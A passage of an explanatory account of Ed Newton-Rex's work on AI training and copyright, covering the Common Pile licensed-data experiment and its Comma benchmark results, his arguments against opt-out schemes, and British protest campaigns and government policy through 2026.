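As Holloway noted, OpenAI claimed in 2023 that it would be impossible to train AI without copyrighted material. AI companies use this claim to defend training without permission, although developers can license copyrighted work.

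It is least convincing outside text. Stable Audio had been trained on licensed recordings alone. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an 'Ethical' AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025) describes a commercial video model whose maker says it used only licensed footage. In PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025), Bria's chief executive claims that smaller, licensed models can perform as well as larger ones trained on scraped data. He was promoting a product, and Bria's later disclosure shows that "licensed" may not cover every component.

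Certification is harder for text models. In early 2024 Newton-Rex said he knew of no large language model that could pass, and that he probably would not set GPT-3's words to music again. KL3M passed soon afterwards, and Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* called this a blow to the AI companies' claim. The blow was small, because KL3M's developers had avoided the licensing problem by using text that hardly anyone charges for. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that KL3M's dataset consists almost entirely of government documents.

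Kandpal and colleagues ran a much better test. They gathered about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of YouTube videos. They left out AI-generated text because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be openly licensed. After they removed duplicates and low-quality text, 1.8 terabytes remained.

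They first compared datasets by training small, otherwise identical models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection, and giving them seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the new collection averaged 40.8%, higher than the models trained on other openly licensed datasets. The model trained on KL3M's dataset came last with 36.2%, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, came first with 43.7%.

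Then they trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters (adjustable values) each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They used nine tests of knowledge and reasoning and two of coding to compare these with models of the same size trained on as much unlicensed text. The table gives some of the results, and averages recalculated without the coding tests.

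| Model | Training tokens | Average of all 11 tests (%) | Average without coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (1T) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma (2T) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma roughly matched its rivals, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody can train a useful language model without unlicensed text. But its good averages came from coding, where programmers have long shared their work under open licences. It fell slightly behind on the other nine tests. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, where the version of Comma with the smaller training budget scored 62.6% and Llama 76.2%. Kandpal and colleagues point out that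 familiarity with personal blogs, hobbies and sports helps on HellaSwag, and that openly licensed text seldom covers these. The missing material therefore does seem to be useful for training.

The rival models were also old, with Llama and Llama 2 dating from 2023. Qwen3, a small model from 2025, did far better than both Comma and the Llamas, scoring 94.5% on one of the coding tests against 44.2% for the better Comma model. That test asks for single short functions, whereas today's leading models, which are well beyond Qwen3, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Comma's results don't show whether licensed text could support models like these.

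The obvious obstacle is the amount of data. The cleaned collection has roughly 460 billion tokens, about an eightieth of what Qwen3 was trained on. To reach two trillion, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they think a different mixture would have worked better. The supply is growing, and about half of the original collection dates from 2020 or later.

Checking ownership is also slow. People often repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant, so the Common Pile researchers dropped several well-known collections and checked the thousand largest websites in their web sample by hand. In June 2026, the EFF's Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that a California bill requiring developers to list the copyrighted works they train on would be "practically impossible" to obey, because online ownership records are so often missing or wrong. Using only sources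 with reliable records, as the Common Pile suggests, would partly solve this problem but exclude most of the web.

Strict rules might exclude some of the Common Pile too. Its old books are in the public domain in the United States, but Fairly Trained requires that status worldwide. An open licence is also not always consent in Newton-Rex's sense. Kandpal and colleagues concede that people who chose one did not necessarily have AI training in mind.

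They did not test paid licences. A developer with enough money could add newspapers, recent books and magazines to the free material, which would provide more text and better coverage of everyday subjects. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Most of the companies on Fairly Trained's list could not afford that, but the largest developers, none of which is on the list, might be able to.

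## Campaigns over AI training and copyright, 2024 to 2026

Fairly Trained could influence only the companies that wanted its certificate. From late 2024, Newton-Rex also tried to influence governments, mainly Britain's, by getting large numbers of artists to protest together.

He began with the Statement on AI Training in October 2024, a single sentence that calls the unlicensed use of creative works for AI training a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the people behind them and says it must not be permitted. Thom Yorke of Radiohead, the actor Julianne Moore and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA signed early on, and the total has since passed 50,000. The statement was easy to sign because its demand was so limited. It doesn't address whether musicians or record companies should decide on training and who should get the money, which the two groups disagree about.

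### The British proposal

British copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. One exception lets researchers mine data for non-commercial purposes. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to change the law. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the consultation's four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception for data mining, or create that exception with an opt-out.

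Under an opt-out, developers may train on a work unless its rights holder has objected. The government preferred this option, along with measures to make developers more open about their training data. It presumably looked like a compromise, since developers would get their data and rights holders could still refuse.

The press had reported in the autumn that ministers favoured an opt-out, and Newton-Rex responded in November with an essay, *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), which makes ten arguments against the idea.

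### Why an objection does not follow the work

His first argument is that rights holders cannot opt out copies of their work that other people control. Most opt-outs rely on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) what not to collect. The file covers only that website. A composer can block every AI crawler from her own site, but if a choir films her piece and posts it on YouTube, a crawler that arrives there will check YouTube's file, not hers. The same problem arises with photographs that appear in advertisements on other sites and with screenshots of newspaper articles that people share.

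The alternative is to attach the objection to the work itself, as metadata (information stored inside a file). But X removes some metadata when a user uploads a picture, and plain text cannot carry any. Newton-Rex also considered a central register of opted-out works, with software to search training data for them. He thought the software would miss altered versions, bootleg recordings, and songs or lyrics that form part of something else. Smart glasses make all this harder, because Meta had confirmed that it might train on images its glasses capture, and a painting seen through them has neither a web address nor metadata.

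Newton-Rex concluded that no opt-out scheme could ever work, including those not yet invented. That goes too far, because Parliament could let an objection cover a work wherever it appears and make developers liable for any copy they used anyway. Copyright has never depended on detecting every infringement. His argument does hold against any scheme built on robots.txt, which is by far the most common kind.

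The problem of identifying works would also arise under the opt-in rule he prefers. A developer would have to know who owned each file before using it, which the Common Pile researchers found to be slow work. A developer who could not find out would have to leave the file out, whereas under an opt-out rule the uncertainty favours the developer.

### Who opts out

The essay's other main argument is that most people miss the chance to opt out. Newton-Rex cited Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and found in July 2024 that 16% of its 100 most visited sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with about 3% of the top million. In February 2024, more than 40% of the 100 leading English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers, although publishers had more reason than most to know about the problem. Yet in a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New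 Zealand, 95% said developers must ask permission. He inferred that people who object in principle either don't know they can opt out or don't get round to it, and that small rights holders suffer most because they have nobody to watch for opt-outs. When the teaching platform Udemy ran an opt-out, many of its teachers heard about it only after it had closed.

Newton-Rex had some experience of opt-outs. Only about 10% of AudioSparx's artists opted out of the Stable Audio deal, and he later told Parliament that the others had "missed the email" or were unsure what it meant. That may be true of many, but the deal also promised artists a share of the revenue, and some probably stayed in for the money. In a survey of 1,000 artists by the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for artists, 84% said they would license their work for training if paid. The government's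 proposed opt-out included no payment, so the AudioSparx figure is weak evidence about how many artists would use it.

Newton-Rex wrote that rights holders could not refuse training without also vanishing from search engines that use AI. This was an overstatement even then, since OpenAI had separate crawlers for search and for training, and a site could block one and admit the other. But blocking only the training crawlers means keeping up with a changing list, and he pointed out that even well-resourced publishers fail to block them all. Anyone who hesitates, perhaps because they had never thought about AI before the notice arrived, may decide only after the next model has been trained.

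Opting out also takes effect slowly. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and OpenAI did not open it to all developers until July 2023, so a writer who objected in between would still have seen a model trained on her work go on sale. Nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. No company had retrained its models from scratch when it introduced an opt-out, so Newton-Rex believes the schemes implicitly excuse earlier copying. Developers can also keep using synthetic data from a model trained on the opted-out works.

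Finally, Newton-Rex objected to the work involved in opting out. He listed the places where he had put his own music, including MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify, two publishers and his website, and doubted that he could opt all of it out. He would also have to opt out everything he published in future, although copyright protects a new work automatically.

In a shorter version for his blog, also called *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, he accepted opt-outs for organ donation, pensions and marketing emails, where staying silent does the person no harm or the choice is put clearly in front of them. He argued that AI training meets neither condition, because the model may compete with the person who stayed silent and no developer has to contact that person first. This objection is more persuasive than the technical ones because better software would not resolve it.

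The same post calls the European Union's AI Act a "truly terrible piece of legislation" for rights holders, because developers read it as permission to train on anything not opted out. But the opt-out dates from a 2019 EU copyright directive, which the AI Act built on.

### The album, and the other campaigns

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, Newton-Rex released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings made in empty studios and performance spaces. It credits about 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn, Annie Lennox and Hans Zimmer. The one-word titles of its 12 tracks, read in order, form a demand that ministers not "legalise music theft" to help AI companies. The producer, Beni Giles, asked contributors for the sound of a room without musicians rather than complete silence, with an electric fan or an open window if necessary. The album reached number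 38 on the British download chart, and the profits went to the charity Help Musicians. Paul McCartney added a track of tape hiss and clattering to the vinyl edition that November.

Newton-Rex was one of many campaigners. On the day the album came out, national and regional newspapers ran matching front pages for Make It Fair, a news industry campaign against the same proposal. McCartney and Elton John had criticised the proposal in January. In the House of Lords, the film-maker Beeban Kidron led a long attempt to add a duty of disclosure to a data bill. The Commons repeatedly rejected the duty, but the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

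The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the government's preferred option. Many used template letters that campaigners had circulated, so the total partly reflects how well the campaigns were organised, as well as what people thought. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan, because they thought an exception with an opt-out would still leave Britain stricter than its competitors.

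### The case for an exception, and his reply

Supporters of an exception argue that AI companies will go to countries whose laws suit them. The government's report accepts that developers often train their models in the most permissive countries, and many technology companies told ministers that exceptions would support innovation in Britain. Supporters also argue that learning from a work should not require permission. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and on this view a model takes only facts and patterns from its training data, as the US Justice Department has argued in the OpenAI litigation.

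Newton-Rex replied to much of this on 2 December 2025, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The other two witnesses came from DACS and the Copyright Licensing Agency, so the committee's members put the developers' case (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Viscount Colville told him that companies had repeatedly warned that strict rules would keep them away. Newton-Rex said that if a company had "stolen half the world's work" he was "perfectly fine with putting them off coming here".

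He also denied that copyright explained Britain's position. Google, Facebook and Twitter, which predate generative AI, were not built in Britain either, he said. This shows that Britain has other disadvantages, but copyright could still add to them. The government doesn't know whether it does. In its report, it describes the evidence as "limited and uncertain", and is unsure how much investment a change in the law would attract and how much good that investment would do.

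He answered the argument about learning by saying that the purpose of the copying matters more than the process. He cited the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, under which exceptions must not "unreasonably prejudice" an author's legitimate interests, and said that training a competitor on an author's work does so. Nicholas Caddick, a senior barrister, had also concluded that the government's plan might breach the treaty. But Japan and the members of the EU have signed it too, and they already have exceptions for data mining.

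A British rule also has limited reach. Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI in London because, as Newton-Rex told the committee, it could not prove that the training had happened in Britain. He was sure Stability would otherwise have lost, though no judge ruled on the point. A company can avoid such a claim by training abroad and selling the model in Britain. Newton-Rex wanted Britain to press for stronger protection internationally, which would help only if the United States and China agreed.

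### Licensing and disclosure

Most of the hearing was about why developers don't buy more licences. Newton-Rex told the committee that they could but chose not to. He knew of at least 30 large deals made before 2025, on very different terms. HarperCollins was licensing books at $5,000 each, while Stability had paid for its music with a share of revenue. He said there were not more deals because developers copied each other. Once some had trained on pirated books, others could do the same and expect not to be the only ones if they were caught. He also said that investors had turned down companies that paid for data because their rivals didn't pay.

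He also blamed ministers. By his count they had told the Commons at least nine times that the law on training was uncertain, which gave British companies a reason to wait in case it changed. Reema Selhi of DACS supported him on this. Her organisation had approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many had said they would wait for the outcome of the consultation.

Newton-Rex most wanted compulsory disclosure. He proposed that developers publish enough for an outsider to reconstruct the training data: which bulk collections they used, how they filtered them, and which web addresses they visited and when. Companies had told the committee that this would be too expensive. Newton-Rex replied that they already keep such records because they will need them for the next model, and that they hide them mainly for fear of lawsuits. Selhi was willing to accept confidential disclosure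 to licensing bodies, but Newton-Rex insisted that it be public because a composer working alone has no other way to check.

This is a good answer on cost from somebody who had assembled training data himself. Developers will resist a public list because it would supply evidence for every claim against them, including claims they might defeat.

### The empty book and the government's retreat

Newton-Rex held his third mass protest at the London Book Fair, which opened on 10 March 2026. The protest was a book, *Don't Steal This Book*, that contains only its authors' names. Lovelace reported in *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book* that nearly 10,000 authors took part, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Malorie Blackman and Richard Osman. The Society of Authors, the Publishers Association and Penguin Random House supported the protest. The campaign wrote on the back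 cover that the government "must not legalise book theft", as Mouriquand reported in *'Don’t Steal This Book'*, and used its website to ask ministers to rule the idea out.

His language had hardened by then. When he left Stability in 2023, he saw no malice in the AI companies, but he now described their industry as built on stolen work and said that this was "not a victimless crime". "Theft" is a better slogan than "unlicensed reproduction", but using it treats a disputed legal question as settled.

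Eight days after the fair opened, ministers published the report that the 2025 Act required. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), they said they no longer had a preferred option. They had previously favoured an exception with an opt-out, but said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected it.

The authors had asked the government to rule out a copyright exception, but it did not. It promised not to change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work, and did not intervene in the licensing market. It also announced a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated material, a review of creators' control of their work online, and a working group on helping small creative organisations license their work. It went ahead with the Creative Content Exchange,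 a marketplace for cultural material that Newton-Rex had called "a solution in search of a problem".

The report also proposed ending copyright for works a computer generates without a human author, which British law has protected since 1988. Jukedeck probably relied on that protection when it claimed copyright in every track its software made.

The book can't have caused the retreat, because the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, had already told Newton-Rex at the December hearing that the two responsible ministers were speaking of a "reset" and had no preferred option. His earlier work may have contributed. When the government replied to the committee's report in May, Keeley said the opt-out plan would have been "unworkable" and unfair to individual rights holders (Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)). Newton-Rex had made both objections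 to her committee, but Selhi and thousands of respondents to the consultation had also made the second. Press accounts tend to credit more famous people. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) names McCartney and John in its headline.

### Since the retreat

Ministers have made little visible progress since. Edward Phelan started a petition for compulsory disclosure, which passed the 10,000 signatures that require an official reply. In its response of 27 August, published with Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it was still considering what developers could reasonably provide and had not decided whether to legislate.

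After a reorganisation of government departments, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked who was now in charge of the subject, when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin, and whether the labelling taskforce would still report in the autumn.

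Australia's government rejected an exception for data mining in 2025, and Selhi told the Lords committee that this had encouraged licensing there. But by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK, a leaked plan showed that Australia was considering an opt-out like the one Britain had dropped.

### Work, and his present posts

Newton-Rex's concerns now extend beyond copyright. In a 2025 Guardian article, *For Silicon Valley, AI isn't just about replacing some jobs*, he described a dinner in San Francisco where an investor told startup founders that they could replace the world's workers and collect their salaries. He argued that people outside the industry should take this ambition seriously. In 2017 he had expected AI to take some jobs in every industry but still argued for going ahead.

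As of December 2026 he runs Fairly Trained and also holds positions at King's College London and Stanford University.
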